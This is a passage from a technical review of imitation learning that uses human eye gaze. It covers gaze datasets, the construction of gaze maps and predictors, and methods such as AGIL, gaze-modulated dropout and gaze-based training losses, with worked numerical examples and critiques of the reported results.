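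*DADA-2000* (2019) applies the laboratory method to crowd-sourced videos of accidents, because the critical situations in BDD-A don't end in real crashes. Zhuang and colleagues report that it has 20 viewers and 658,000 frames, but no vehicle data. Even with such data, accident videos would make poor demonstrations for a policy that copies the driver.

| Dataset | Whose gaze | Amount | Actions | Use |
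|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-HEAD | Players, game pauses | 117 hours, 20 games | Key presses | Policy or gaze predictor |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, Atari | Players, 10–20 frames a second | 1,160 minutes, 15 games | Controller actions | Policy or gaze predictor |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues, CARLA | Drivers at a monitor | 71 minutes, 10 tasks | Steering, throttle, brake | Policy or gaze predictor |
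| AEGIS | Drivers in a headset | 600 minutes, 6 scenarios | Throttle and brake | Policy or gaze predictor |
| DR(eye)VE | Drivers in real cars | 6 hours | Speed and course only | Mainly gaze predictor |
| BDD-A | Laboratory viewers | 3.5 hours | From a different person | Gaze predictor |
| DADA-2000 | Laboratory viewers | 658,000 frames | None | Gaze predictor |

### Gaze that stays on the road ahead

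Drivers spend most of their time looking at the vanishing point, where the road meets the horizon. Palazzi and colleagues measured this by averaging all the gaze maps in a drive and correlating each stretch with the average. The correlation fell below 0.3 in only 108,060 of the 555,000 frames, about 20%. Annotators sorted these frames by hand into four groups. In "acting" frames, the driver's gaze goes with a manoeuvre such as a turn or an overtake. In "inattentive" frames, the driver looks at things like advertisements. In "subjective" frames, the driver's gaze depends on experience, as when a driver looks at a road sign that a regular on that road would ignore. The last group contains measurement errors.

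Because gaze clusters in the middle of the image, it is less informative than one might expect from the hours of recording. A map that always marks the centre would be roughly right for most frames and needs no eye tracker. It would already steer a policy away from the dashboard in de Haan and colleagues' example. Recorded gaze can add the most in the other frames, where the driver looks at a child near the kerb or a light above the junction. The acting group contains many of these frames, but it is only part of the 20%.

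Networks trained on such data tend to learn the shortcut. Xia and colleagues report that models trained on DR(eye)VE often become vanishing point detectors. Their own model, trained on BDD-A, similarly predicted a blob in the centre of every frame until they added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They also measured how far each frame's gaze map differed from the average map for its clip, and showed the model the unusual frames more often. This improved its predictions on the whole test set and on the most critical frames.

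The same weighting might help a policy with the copycat problem, because unusual gaze may come just before a change of action.

### From gaze points to a map

An eye tracker outputs points, but most of the training methods need a gaze map. Researchers usually make one by placing a Gaussian, a smooth round hill of weights, at each gaze point. Its width, σ, allows for the tracker's error and the size of the area the person sees sharply. Zhang and colleagues set σ to one degree of visual angle for Atari-HEAD, the radius of the central 2° of sharp vision. Zhuang and colleagues use the same width.

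Banayeeanzade and colleagues also include gaze from neighbouring frames. Their map for frame i, before scaling, is:

$$\bar{g}_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\, \mathcal{N}\big([x_{i+j}, y_{i+j}],\ \gamma^2 \beta^{-2|j|} I\big)$$

Here $(x_{i+j}, y_{i+j})$ is the gaze point j frames after frame i, or before it if j is negative, and the sum covers k frames on each side. Each $\mathcal{N}$ is a Gaussian centred on that point, and the identity matrix I makes it round. The width for the current frame is γ. Since α and β are both below 1, Gaussians from more distant frames are fainter and wider. The last step scales the sum so its values run from 0 to 1.

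The past frames represent what the player still remembers from earlier glances. The future frames are included because people often look at an object shortly before it matters, as the studies of tea-making showed. These frames are available because training happens after the recording is complete.

For Atari, the settings are α = 0.7, β = 0.99 and γ = 15. A two-dimensional Gaussian with width σ has a peak of 1/(2πσ²), so widening it also lowers it. Compared with the current frame's peak, the peak for a gaze point j frames away is therefore:

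$$\alpha^{|j|}\beta^{2|j|}$$

With j = 3, this is 0.7³ × 0.99⁶ = 0.343 × 0.941, or about 0.32. Nearly all of the drop comes from α.

| Frames away | Peak relative to current frame | Width σ | Time at 10 frames a second | Time at 20 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 15.0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| 1 | 0.69 | 15.2 | 100 ms | 50 ms |
| 3 | 0.32 | 15.5 | 300 ms | 150 ms |
| 6 | 0.10 | 15.9 | 600 ms | 300 ms |
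| 10 | 0.02 | 16.6 | 1,000 ms | 500 ms |

Adding up the frames gives more weight to fixations than to saccades. Suppose the player looks at an enemy ship for a while, then jumps to a diver far away on the screen and stays there, and the tracker catches one sample in the middle of the jump. In the map for that middle frame, the mid-jump sample has a weight of 1. If the sum covers many frames, the weights for the ship and the diver each add up to about 2.2, so the empty water between them gets less than half the weight of either. One frame later, the diver has the highest peak, and the ship's peak is about half as high.

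The paper gives no value for k and no unit for γ. If γ is in pixels of the recorded image, a circle with a radius of one σ covers π × 15² = 707 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 Atari frame, or about a tenth. For CARLA, where γ is 30 and α is 0.8, the circle would cover about a twentieth of the image. Anyone reusing these numbers should check the unit in the released code, because 15 pixels on a full-size monitor would be a tiny spot.

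On the same reading, the maps for the two Atari sets differ greatly in width. A circle with a radius of one degree covers about 0.25% of the Atari-HEAD screen, while the newer map's circle covers a share about 40 times as large. A policy trained on the Atari-HEAD maps therefore gets much more precise guidance about where to look. Differences in map width may partly explain why gaze methods give different results.

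For DR(eye)VE, Palazzi and colleagues combine frames differently. They take the 25 frames around the current one, which cover a second, and shift each gaze point to where the same part of the scene now appears in the image. Then, at every pixel, they keep the highest of the 25 values:

$$F_t(x,y) = \max_{i}\ \mathcal{N}\big((x,y)\,|\,H_{t+i}^{t}\, p_{t+i},\ \Sigma\big)$$

In this formula, $p_{t+i}$ is the gaze point in frame t + i, $H_{t+i}^{t}$ is the shift into the current frame, and Σ sets the width. Because the map keeps the maximum, a quick glance at a traffic light leaves as strong a mark as a long look at the road. An earlier version of the dataset smoothed gaze over time and lost such glances.

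The choice between a sum and a maximum matters for causal confusion. A driver may need only a brief glance to see that a light has turned red. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' sum, a glance of one or two frames soon becomes faint compared with a long look at the car ahead, although the light may be why the driver brakes. The maximum preserves brief glances at the light, but also irrelevant ones, such as a glance at an advertisement. The sum also leaves old gaze points where they were on the screen. If a pedestrian has walked on since the driver looked, the older part of the map marks empty pavement, and only the fading and widening of older points compensate for this.

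### Predicted gaze

Many methods train on maps from a gaze-prediction network, which learns from recordings to estimate where a person would look in a given image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *AGIL*, trained such a network for Atari as the first step of their imitation method. The Atari-HEAD version takes four consecutive grey frames. Three convolutional layers reduce them to a compact set of features, and three further layers expand these back into a map. Zhang, Walshe and colleagues trained a separate network for each game with this loss:

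$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{u} q_u \,\log\!\Big(\frac{q_u}{p_u + \epsilon} + \epsilon\Big)$$

Here $q_u$ is the value of the recorded gaze map at pixel u, $p_u$ is the predicted value there, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Saran and colleagues used the same kind of Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare agents with players.

They trained the network on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. The usual measure is the probability that the network rates a place the player looked at above one the player didn't. It averaged 0.971 over the 20 games, where chance is 0.5. This measure is lenient because most of the screen is far from the gaze point and easy to rule out. The correlation between predicted and recorded maps is a harder test. It averaged 0.58, ranging from 0.45 in Ms. Pac-Man to 0.70 in Enduro. Gaze seems harder to predict in games with several things to watch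 at once.

The most practical reason to use predicted gaze is that some methods need a gaze map while the policy is playing, when no person is there to provide one. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) describes one such method, which has a built-in gaze predictor. A predictor can also fill gaps in a recording. The release notes for *Atari-HEAD* list the share of frames in each session with fewer than ten gaze samples, usually because the player blinked. Saran and colleagues' method doesn't need gaze during play, but they trained on predicted maps so that their method and competing methods had the same input.

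Predicting gaze can also average out personal habits. Zhuang and colleagues give this as their reason for training a network on all their drivers instead of using each person's gaze directly. If one driver in 20 looks at a billboard, the network will mostly learn to ignore it. But it will also lose useful glances that are rare, and it will reproduce any irrelevant gaze that most drivers share.

The drawback of predicting gaze is that the policy's training then depends on a second learned model, which can have its own faults. Its predictions may rely on a spurious cue or default to the middle of the road. If it has to run while the policy is driving, it receives the same unfamiliar scenes as the policy and may fail in the same places. Recorded gaze avoids these problems because it comes from a person who saw the real scene.

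Recent models predict drivers' gaze better, but they remain weakest in accidents. In *FocusDrive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) adapted a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, and tested it on 21,985 frames from existing gaze datasets. Its correlation with recorded gaze was 0.64 for normal driving, 0.67 for the braking scenes from BDD-A and 0.52 for the accidents from DADA-2000. ConvNeXt, a standard image network, reached 0.57, 0.57 and 0.38. The vision-language model also received a written description of each scene, which a car would have to generate for itself. Their main comparison doesn't include a fixed central blob, so it's hard to tell how much of the score for normal driving comes from predicting that drivers look straight ahead.

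### Errors in the finished map

Calibration matters most when objects are small. Zhang and colleagues calibrated the tracker on 16 points before each session and checked it again on the same points afterwards. The average error was 0.40°, or about one pixel in an 84 by 84 frame. The headset in AEGIS is accurate to between 0.5° and 1.1°. For driving, software also has to transfer the gaze point from the glasses' view to the roof camera's view by matching details in the two images. When the matching fails, or the light is extreme, the map can mark the wrong object.

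Delay affects gaze as well as actions. If a player reacts in 300 milliseconds, the look that prompted the action came three frames earlier at 10 frames a second and six frames earlier at 20. With the Atari settings above, that look has 0.32 of the current frame's weight at 10 frames a second but only 0.10 at 20, unless the player's eyes have stayed in the same place. The decay is set per frame, so the same settings cover different lengths of time for players at different frame rates. Setting the decay in milliseconds would easily correct this.

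Eye trackers can't detect distraction directly. Banayeeanzade and colleagues dealt with it by discarding whole episodes, which works for short simulator drives but would throw out much of a long one. In DR(eye)VE, annotators judged afterwards whether the driver had been inattentive, based on what the driver was looking at. *CoCAtt* objects that such labels don't necessarily reflect the driver's state of mind. For example, a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else.

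The width of the hills is the only source of error in the map that researchers can choose. If the hills are too narrow, a small tracking error puts the peak beside the object, and the map leaves out things the person noticed in their peripheral vision. If they are too broad, the map includes the neighbours of whatever the person looked at, which may include the spurious cue. With σ at 15 pixels, a symbol 15 pixels from the gaze point still has 61% of the peak weight, and one 30 pixels away, over a third of the frame's width, has 14%. Atari-HEAD's one-degree hills are only two or three pixels wide on this scale, so they would give both symbols almost no weight.

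A narrow map helps only if the policy network can use its detail. In one of Saran and colleagues' networks, the layer they compare with the gaze map has 7 by 7 cells, so each cell stands for a block 12 pixels wide. If the ball and the spurious cue fall in the same block, even perfectly recorded gaze can't separate them at that layer.

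## Giving gaze to the policy as a mask, an extra input or a dropout pattern

The most direct way to use a gaze map is to change the policy's input so that the places where a person would look stand out. A policy trained this way usually needs a gaze map for every image it acts on, so it depends on a gaze predictor while it runs.

### A masked copy of the image

In AGIL, short for Attention Guided Imitation Learning, Zhang, Liu and colleagues multiply the game image I by the predicted gaze map g, pixel by pixel. The product is bright where a player would look and dark elsewhere. One set of convolutional layers, F₂, processes this masked image, while another, F₁, processes the original. The policy averages the two outputs and turns them into a probability for each of the 18 Atari actions:

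$$\pi(a \mid I) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big[F_1(I) + F_2(I \odot g)\big]\Big)_a$$

The policy still receives the original image because a player may act on something remembered from an earlier glance, and the current gaze map would leave that part of the image dark.

Three amateurs played eight games for 1,335 minutes in total, in the same frame-by-frame mode as Atari-HEAD. The table shows how often plain cloning and AGIL each predicted the player's action, and their average scores over 100 episodes.

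| Game | Accuracy, cloning | Accuracy, AGIL | Score, cloning | Score, AGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 81.5% | 86.2% | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| Freeway | 96.7% | 96.4% | 29.6 | 30.6 |
| Enduro | 60.6% | 61.9% | 240 | 296 |
| River Raid | 72.5% | 72.5% | 2,420 | 3,339 |
| Seaquest | 46.0% | 61.6% | 252 | 789 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 54.6% | 70.6% | 1,070 | 1,755 |
| Centipede | 61.9% | 67.0% | 5,543 | 9,515 |
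| Venture | 46.7% | 53.3% | 363 | 468 |

AGIL scored higher in every game, including River Raid, where it predicted the player's actions no better. But attention may not explain all of the gain. The policy receives one frame, whereas the gaze predictor receives four frames and an estimate of motion. In Breakout, the gaze map might therefore tell the policy whether the ball is rising or falling, which a single frame doesn't show, because players look ahead to where the ball is going. A cloned policy that also received four frames would have been a fairer comparison. The gaze map could also carry hints about the player's recent actions, which a copycat policy uses.

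Later groups got weaker results from AGIL. Saran and colleagues ran it on 20 games, where it beat cloning by an average of 52.3% with 300 minutes of play per game and 10.1% with 15 minutes. With both amounts, it did worse than cloning in eight games. They also found that some of the gain comes from the extra parameters in the second pathway. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) used one player's recordings of three games for training. AGIL beat cloning in Seaquest (193 to 139) but lost in Asterix (228 to 306) and was slightly behind in Freeway.

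### The map as a fourth channel

*ViSaRL* (Liang, Thomason and Bıyık, 2024) adds a saliency map to the image as a fourth channel, alongside the unchanged red, green and blue. Its maps come from mouse clicks instead of eye tracking. An annotator clicks on whatever matters for the task, and software places a Gaussian at each click. A predictor trained on a handful of these maps then produces maps for all the other images. Banayeeanzade and colleagues later used the same design with recorded gaze.

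The clicks seem to have been necessary. When Liang and colleagues tried a predictor trained only on a general dataset of eye-catching objects, it consistently picked out the robot arm and missed the drawer handle the robot had to pull.

They compared several ways of using the map on four simulated tasks: reaching for a target, opening a drawer, opening a tap and opening a door. They trained these policies by reinforcement learning, with three runs per method.

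| Input to the policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Image | 46% |
| Image with the map as a fourth channel | 58% |
| Image multiplied by the map | 36% |
| Map alone | 5% |

The policy did worse with masked images than with plain images in all four tasks. Liang and colleagues suggest that masked images of different situations look too similar for it to tell apart. This result is the most direct evidence that a mask on its own removes too much information.

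They also built a transformer version, which cuts the image and the map into patches. During pretraining, the network receives only a quarter of the patches and learns to reconstruct the rest, so it has to learn how the image and the map relate. Average success was 48% for a network pretrained on images alone and 65% for one that used maps both in pretraining and while acting. A network that used maps only in pretraining reached 57%, so it kept about half of the gain without needing a map while acting.

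Liang and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train a real robot arm on four tasks, such as putting an apple in a bowl, with ten demonstrations of each. Adding predicted maps raised successes from 14 to 27 out of 40. Two of the tasks included distractor objects, so the result suggests the maps may help policies ignore spurious cues, although ten attempts per task is a small sample.

### A gate that switches gaze off

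Some gaze has little to do with the next action. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani) therefore lets the network learn when to use gaze. A gaze predictor turns the last four frames into a set of features and a gaze map, and the method keeps only the highest tenth of the map's values. A small gating network takes the same features and outputs c, either 0 or 1. The method multiplies the map by c and passes the result, together with the frame features, to the layers that choose an action. When c is 0, the policy acts on the frame alone, as in plain behavioral cloning.

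The gate starts closed and opens only if training on the player's actions changes its weights. In an example from Breakout, it stayed closed while the ball was moving away from the paddle and opened as the ball came back. The gate used gaze in 37% of frames in Asterix and Breakout but only 7% in Seaquest. The table gives average scores over 30 runs. The random gate opens with probability one half in each frame.

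| Game | Cloning | AGIL | Random gate | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 247 | 410 | 408 | 608 |
| Breakout | 1.8 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| Centipede | 528 | 12,099 | 7,086 | 13,023 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 265 | 1,008 | 542 | 1,258 |
| Phoenix | 4,461 | 3,503 | 4,019 | 4,905 |
| Seaquest | 104 | 233 | 231 | 305 |

The learned gate had the highest average score in five of the six games, even though AGIL predicted the players' actions more accurately in four. Thammineni and colleagues point out that several actions can be equally good at a given moment, so a policy can score well while choosing different actions from the player.

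Some of these comparisons are less convincing than they look. The cloning baseline is very weak in some games. It scored 528 in Centipede, compared with 5,543 in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' experiment. The paper also reports a significant advantage over AGIL in Centipede (p < 0.01), but its means and standard deviations give a t-value of only about 0.8, which is well within chance. The random gate is a useful control, but it opens more often than the learned gate in every game. A gate that opened at random in 7% of Seaquest frames would test more precisely whether the timing matters.

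### Dropping features far from the gaze point

Ordinary dropout switches off features with the same probability everywhere in the image. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze Training by Modulated Dropout Improves Imitation Learning*, make that probability depend on gaze. If g is the gaze map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and d is the maximum dropout probability, the probability of keeping a feature at position (i, j) is:

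$$K_{ij} = 1 - d\,(1 - g_{ij})$$

With d = 0.7, the network always keeps features at the gaze point and keeps those far away 30% of the time. Dropping features at random during driving would make the steering jitter, so after training the method instead multiplies each feature by K, its probability of being kept. This reduces features far from the gaze point to 0.3 of their normal strength. The method does this after each of the first two convolutional layers, so by the third layer those features are at roughly 0.09 of normal strength, ignoring the layers' constant terms. The method adds no parameters to the driving network, but it needs a gaze map for every image.

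The tests used TORCS, a highway driving simulator. The researchers trained the gaze predictor and the driving network on two tracks, then tested them on those two and on three new ones. A companion paper, *Utilizing Eye Gaze to Enhance the Generalization of Imitation Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), compared the dropout method with one that stacks a masked copy of the image on the original. It also tested a fixed blob in the centre of the image in place of gaze. The first two columns of figures give the average steering error. The other columns come from driving on an unfamiliar track, where a person stepped in after each collision or lane departure.

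| Method | Error, familiar tracks | Error, new tracks | Successful overtakes | Distance between infractions, with traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaze | 2.90° | 5.58° | 67.6% | 0.40 km |
| Masked copy, predicted gaze | 2.85° | 4.63° | 85.2% | 0.54 km |
| Masked copy, measured gaze | 2.86° | 4.29° | not tested | not tested |
| Dropout, central blob | 2.84° | 4.67° | not tested | not tested |
| Dropout, predicted gaze | 2.84° | 4.27° | 88.9% | 0.61 km |
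| Dropout, measured gaze | 2.82° | 4.00° | not tested | not tested |

Gaze reduced the error by about a quarter on new tracks while making almost no difference on familiar ones, as one would expect if the plain network relied on scenery that changes from track to track. But the central blob, which needs no eye tracker, gave about 70% of the improvement that predicted gaze gave. Drivers on a highway mostly look straight ahead, so much of the benefit probably comes from ignoring the edges of the image. Chen and colleagues also chose the dropout rates using the average error over all tracks, including the new ones, which makes the new tracks a less independent test.

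### How much of a spurious cue gets through

A plain mask blocks a spurious cue that lies away from the gaze point. If the gaze map is zero over the dashboard, the brake light there is black whether it is on or off. But the mask also removes everything else the person isn't looking at in that moment. A car in the next lane that the driver checked two seconds ago may be blacked out too. Saran and colleagues give this as one of two main drawbacks of masks. The other is that the policy needs a gaze map whenever it runs.

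The more successful designs keep the original image to avoid losing information, but this also makes the cue available to the policy again. AGIL's unmasked pathway receives the brake light at full strength, as does a network that takes the map as a fourth channel. The gated network does too, because its frame features reach the final layers whether the gate is open or closed. The map makes the pedestrian easier to find, but the training loss is still that of plain cloning, so nothing discourages the policy from using the light.

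Gaze-modulated dropout is a compromise. During training, it weakens the light and removes it in most passes, which makes the light unreliable. A pedestrian at the gaze point is always available, so relying on the pedestrian lowers the training loss more reliably. This may be why gaze-modulated dropout did better than AGIL and the fourth channel when Banayeeanzade and colleagues planted a cue in Atari games.

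### When the predicted map is wrong

If the gaze predictor has learned to rely on a spurious cue, the cue can reach the policy through the gaze map. Suppose the predictor puts its weight on the kerb when the brake light is on and on the horizon when it is off. If a pedestrian steps out while the car is moving with the brake light off, the map stays on the horizon and the mask darkens the pedestrian. The car doesn't brake, even though the policy's input never included the light. An engineer who suspects a particular cue should therefore hide it from both the predictor and the policy.

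Even without such a cue, the predictor may fail on things that the demonstrations didn't contain. Take one frame, 320 pixels wide, in which a deer stands at the left of the road. No deer appears in the recordings, so the predictor produces its usual hill of weights at the vanishing point, with a width σ of 30 pixels. The deer is 90 pixels from the peak, where the weight is exp(−90²/(2 × 30²)), or about 0.01. The methods then behave as follows:

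- A plain mask turns the deer almost black, and the policy has nothing to brake for.
- In AGIL, the unmasked pathway may still respond to a large object in the road. Suppose it scores braking 2 points above driving on, which by itself would give an 88% chance of braking. The masked pathway receives a clear road and scores braking 3 points below. The average is half a point in favour of driving on, and the chance of braking falls to 38%.
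- With the map as a fourth channel, the deer's colours are intact but its map value is close to zero. In training, objects with such values rarely mattered, so the network may have learned to discount them.
- If the learned gate happens to be closed, the policy acts on the full image. But the gate learned from the same recordings as the predictor and reads the same features, so it has no dependable way to detect that the map is wrong.
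- Gaze-modulated dropout leaves the deer's features at about a tenth of their normal strength after two layers.

A plain cloned policy might hit the deer, since its training data had no deer either. But it would at least receive the deer's pixels, and if it had learned to brake for large objects ahead, it might brake for the deer. A human driver would look at the deer at once, so the failure comes from using predicted gaze in place of a person's.

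In Liu and colleagues' experiments, using predicted instead of measured gaze changed the steering error by at most 0.02° on familiar tracks. On new tracks, where the predictor's own error was higher, it added 0.27° with dropout and 0.34° with the masked copy. The new tracks came from the same simulator, so a bigger change of surroundings could increase the error much more. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested gaze predictors on a different player from the one who supplied the training data, the average correlation with recorded gaze also fell, from 0.478 to 0.387.

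If the gaze predictor and the policy train on the same demonstrations, the policy learns to rely too heavily on the predicted gaze maps, because the predictor has already fitted those frames and its maps are more accurate there than they will be on new ones. One remedy is to split the recordings in two, train a predictor on each half, and use each predictor to make the maps for the other half. The policy would then train on maps with realistic errors, though still not on the errors caused by something absent from the recordings, such as a deer.

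Prabhakar and colleagues tested such a change in Seaquest. They trained on scenes with at most one or two objects of each type, then ran the policies in scenes with more. Ordinary cloning, a plain mask and AGIL all scored below 200. Their method applies gaze to objects instead of pixels. A network first estimates the probability of facts such as "the enemy is close to the player", and the method multiplies each probability by a weight based on how much of the gaze map falls on the objects involved. Hand-written rules then turn the facts into actions. Gaze raised this system's average score from 2,519 to 6,308 in Asterix, but only from 454 to 502 in Seaquest. The method still depends on the gaze predictor. If an object receives 1% of the predicted gaze, the probability of a fact about that object alone drops from 0.9 to 0.009.

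The same dependence appears in recent work on robots. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) draws a crosshair at the predicted gaze point on the camera image given to the policy. The predictor is off by about 10 pixels in a 224-pixel image, and the paper warns that a misplaced crosshair can mislead the policy. It doesn't yet use the predictor's confidence to remove doubtful crosshairs. Doing so would help with errors made at low confidence, but networks often have high confidence on unfamiliar images. *Look, Focus, Act* (2025), whose policy receives an image that is sharpest around the gaze point, compares a separate gaze predictor with a policy that outputs its next gaze point along with its next movements. The second design keeps gaze and action coordinated, but it has to predict future gaze from the current image, which according to the paper is likely to cause more errors in fast-changing scenes.

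In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025), policies trained on gaze recorded with some demonstration devices occasionally did worse than a policy trained without gaze. One explanation the paper offers is that people using those devices spread their gaze over several things, which makes their gaze harder to predict.

### When changing the input is still the better choice

These methods make most sense when a person's gaze is available while the policy runs, as when an operator supervises a robot through a screen with an eye tracker. Measured gaze can then give the policy information that isn't in the image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues give an example from Seaquest in which two identical enemies are near the submarine, one to the left and one above. The right move depends on which one the player is going for, and the player's gaze shows which it is. A gaze predictor working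 from the same frames can only guess, and a method that uses gaze only in training can't supply this information either.

They are also attractive when the predictor can learn from a wider range of scenes than the policy. Driving demonstrations with actions are expensive to collect, but BDD-A already includes gaze recorded in a laboratory for more than a thousand braking incidents. Pfeiffer, Wengeler and colleagues (2022), in *Visual attention prediction improves performance of autonomous drone racing agents*, trained an attention predictor on gaze from 18 drone pilots, then used it to train a controller. Clicked maps cost even less to collect. Liang and colleagues saw little visible difference between maps from a predictor trained on five annotated frames and one trained on 30. If deer are a problem, an engineer could mark them in a few photographs without recording anyone driving around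 one. The annotator can also deliberately leave out the brake light, which a driver may look at.

If there is no live eye tracker and no extra data for the gaze predictor, changing the policy's input is easiest to justify in a fixed setting, such as a robot at one workbench, where the objects are known and the predictor can be checked on all of them. Gaze-modulated dropout is the natural first choice there because it weakens spurious cues without removing the rest of the scene. A central blob should be tested alongside it because it needs no gaze predictor and performed nearly as well as predicted gaze in highway driving.

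## Using gaze as an extra training loss

A policy can also learn from gaze during training and then run on the camera image alone. Prabhakar and colleagues call gaze used this way privileged information, which means information available in training but not afterwards. The usual method adds a gaze loss to the ordinary loss for predicting actions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{gaze}$$

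The gaze loss is low when some part of the network matches where the person looked, and λ sets the weight of this loss. After training, the policy needs neither an eye tracker nor a gaze predictor, so a misplaced gaze map can't mask a deer in its input. The policy may still respond weakly to the deer if it learned during training to discount the side of the road.

Training can skip the gaze loss on frames without a gaze recording, so not every frame needs one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that their method still worked reasonably well in two Atari games with only 20% of the gaze data.

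### Predicting the gaze point along with the action

*Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (Thakur, Sunbeam and colleagues, 2023) describes Gaze Regularized Imitation Learning (GRIL). One network predicts both the action and the gaze point, and the training loss includes the prediction errors for both.

The task was to find a parked vehicle with a simulated drone and fly up to it. Thakur and colleagues report that GRIL did better than several other gaze methods and also learned to predict where people look.

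The researchers also tested whether the policies could find and follow a moving vehicle, which the demonstrations didn't include. According to the project page, GRIL often did, but so did plain cloning and a policy trained with another gaze loss. The test therefore gives no particular support to GRIL.

GRIL does little to directly discourage a policy from using a spurious cue, because the network can predict gaze perfectly and still use the brake light to choose the action. Any benefit has to be indirect. Learning to predict gaze may teach the encoder to detect vehicles and pedestrians sooner than it would from actions alone, much as predicting speed helped Codevilla and colleagues' driving policies. But Sobol Mark and colleagues' password task showed that an extra prediction can make a policy worse, even when it is relevant to the task.

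Predicting a single point is also a problem when the pilot looks at different places in very similar frames. Suppose the pilot looks half the time at a vehicle 20% of the way across the image, and half the time at a gap between trees 80% of the way across. If training penalises squared error, the best prediction is the average, 50%, where there may be nothing worth seeing. A gaze map can represent both places.

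### Matching a layer's activity to the gaze map

Saran and colleagues compare the gaze map with the last convolutional layer of the policy. In their cloning network, this is the third layer, and its output is a grid of 21 by 21 cells with several channels per cell. A filter combines the channels into one number $f_k$ for each cell k. A softmax then turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to one:

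$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_l e^{f_l}}$$

The gaze map g also adds up to one. The coverage-based gaze loss, or CGL, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from g to p:

$$CGL = \sum_k g_k \log\frac{g_k + \epsilon}{p_k + \epsilon}$$

As in the gaze predictor's loss, ε only prevents division by zero. The full objective weights CGL by α and the action loss by 1 − α. Saran and colleagues also added CGL to two other kinds of imitation learning, one that infers actions from video and one that learns a reward from ranked demonstrations.

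Cells where nobody looked, they write, "do not affect the loss term". This is true of each cell's own term in the sum, which is zero when $g_k$ is zero. But it is misleading about training, because the weights add up to one and attention elsewhere leaves less for the place the player looked at. Ignoring ε, the slope of the loss with respect to a cell's activity is:

$$\frac{\partial\, CGL}{\partial f_k} = p_k - g_k$$

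Where nobody looked, the slope is $p_k$, which is always positive, so each training step on the gaze loss lowers the activity there relative to the gaze point. It lowers the activity more where the policy attends more. CGL therefore discourages attention to the brake light and, equally, to a real cause that the driver noticed without looking at it.

GABRIL, the method from Banayeeanzade and colleagues, also acts on the last convolutional layer. It takes the absolute value of every activation, so that strongly negative values count as activity, and averages over the channels. It then applies a softmax and enlarges the result to the size of the image. With φ standing for these steps and ψ for the encoder, the loss is a mean squared error over N frames and M pixels:

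$$\mathcal{L}_{GP} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_i \|\phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i\|_F^2$$

$\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared differences over all pixels. For driving, Biswas, Pardhi and colleagues (2024) use a different gaze loss, which contrasts what the driver looked at with what the driver didn't.

### An example with four patches

Suppose an image has four patches that contain, in order, a pedestrian, the kerb beside them, a building and the brake light on the dashboard. The driver looks almost entirely at the pedestrian. The table gives the attention of three policies, with the KL loss and the sum of squared errors for each. For simplicity, the gaze map adds up to one under both losses.

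| | Pedestrian | Kerb | Building | Brake light | KL loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's gaze | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Policy A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Policy B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Policy C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.89 | 4.05 | 1.58 |

Policies A and B have the same KL loss, 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.53, because it depends only on the two patches the driver looked at, and both policies give those patches the same attention. The squared error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 for policy A and 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.24 for policy B. Squared error therefore penalises one strong focus away from the gaze point more than the same attention spread thinly. This is useful against a cue like the brake light, which is a single small object.

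The difference in training is smaller than these totals suggest. The KL loss is the same for both policies, but its slope at the brake light is 0.4 for policy A and 0.2 for policy B, so training pushes harder against policy A's stronger focus on the light.

The KL loss has an advantage for Policy C, which has almost stopped attending to the pedestrian. The slope that would restore this attention is 0.89 in size with KL but only about 0.03 with squared error. A softmax hardly responds to small changes in the score of a cell whose weight is already close to zero, and squared error doesn't make up for this. A policy that initially gives the pedestrian little attention could therefore take much longer to correct with squared error.

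GABRIL's gaze map also causes a problem because its highest value, rather than its sum, is one. Suppose the pedestrian now fills the first three patches and the driver also glances at a traffic light in the fourth, which gives a gaze map of (1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3). The policy's attention has to add up to one, so it can't match these values. The closest it can get in squared error is about (0.47, 0.27, 0.27, 0), which comes from subtracting 0.53 from every value and replacing negative results with zero. The traffic light therefore gets no attention, even though the driver looked at it. CGL would scale the same map to (0.34, 0.28, 0.28, 0.10), so the light would keep a tenth of the attention.

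Brief glances are already faint in GABRIL's maps, and this gaze loss can weaken them further. But the action loss can keep the policy's attention on the traffic light if the light is needed to predict braking.

### Attention weights in robot models

Since early 2026, researchers have applied the KL loss to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. These models are transformers that cut each image into patches, represent each patch as a vector called a token, and use attention weights to set how much information passes from one token to another. A gaze loss can act on these weights directly.

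Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, use the last layer of the part that combines vision and language. A vector Q summarises the instruction, and each patch has a vector of its own, which forms one row of the matrix K. The attention over patches is:

$$S = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

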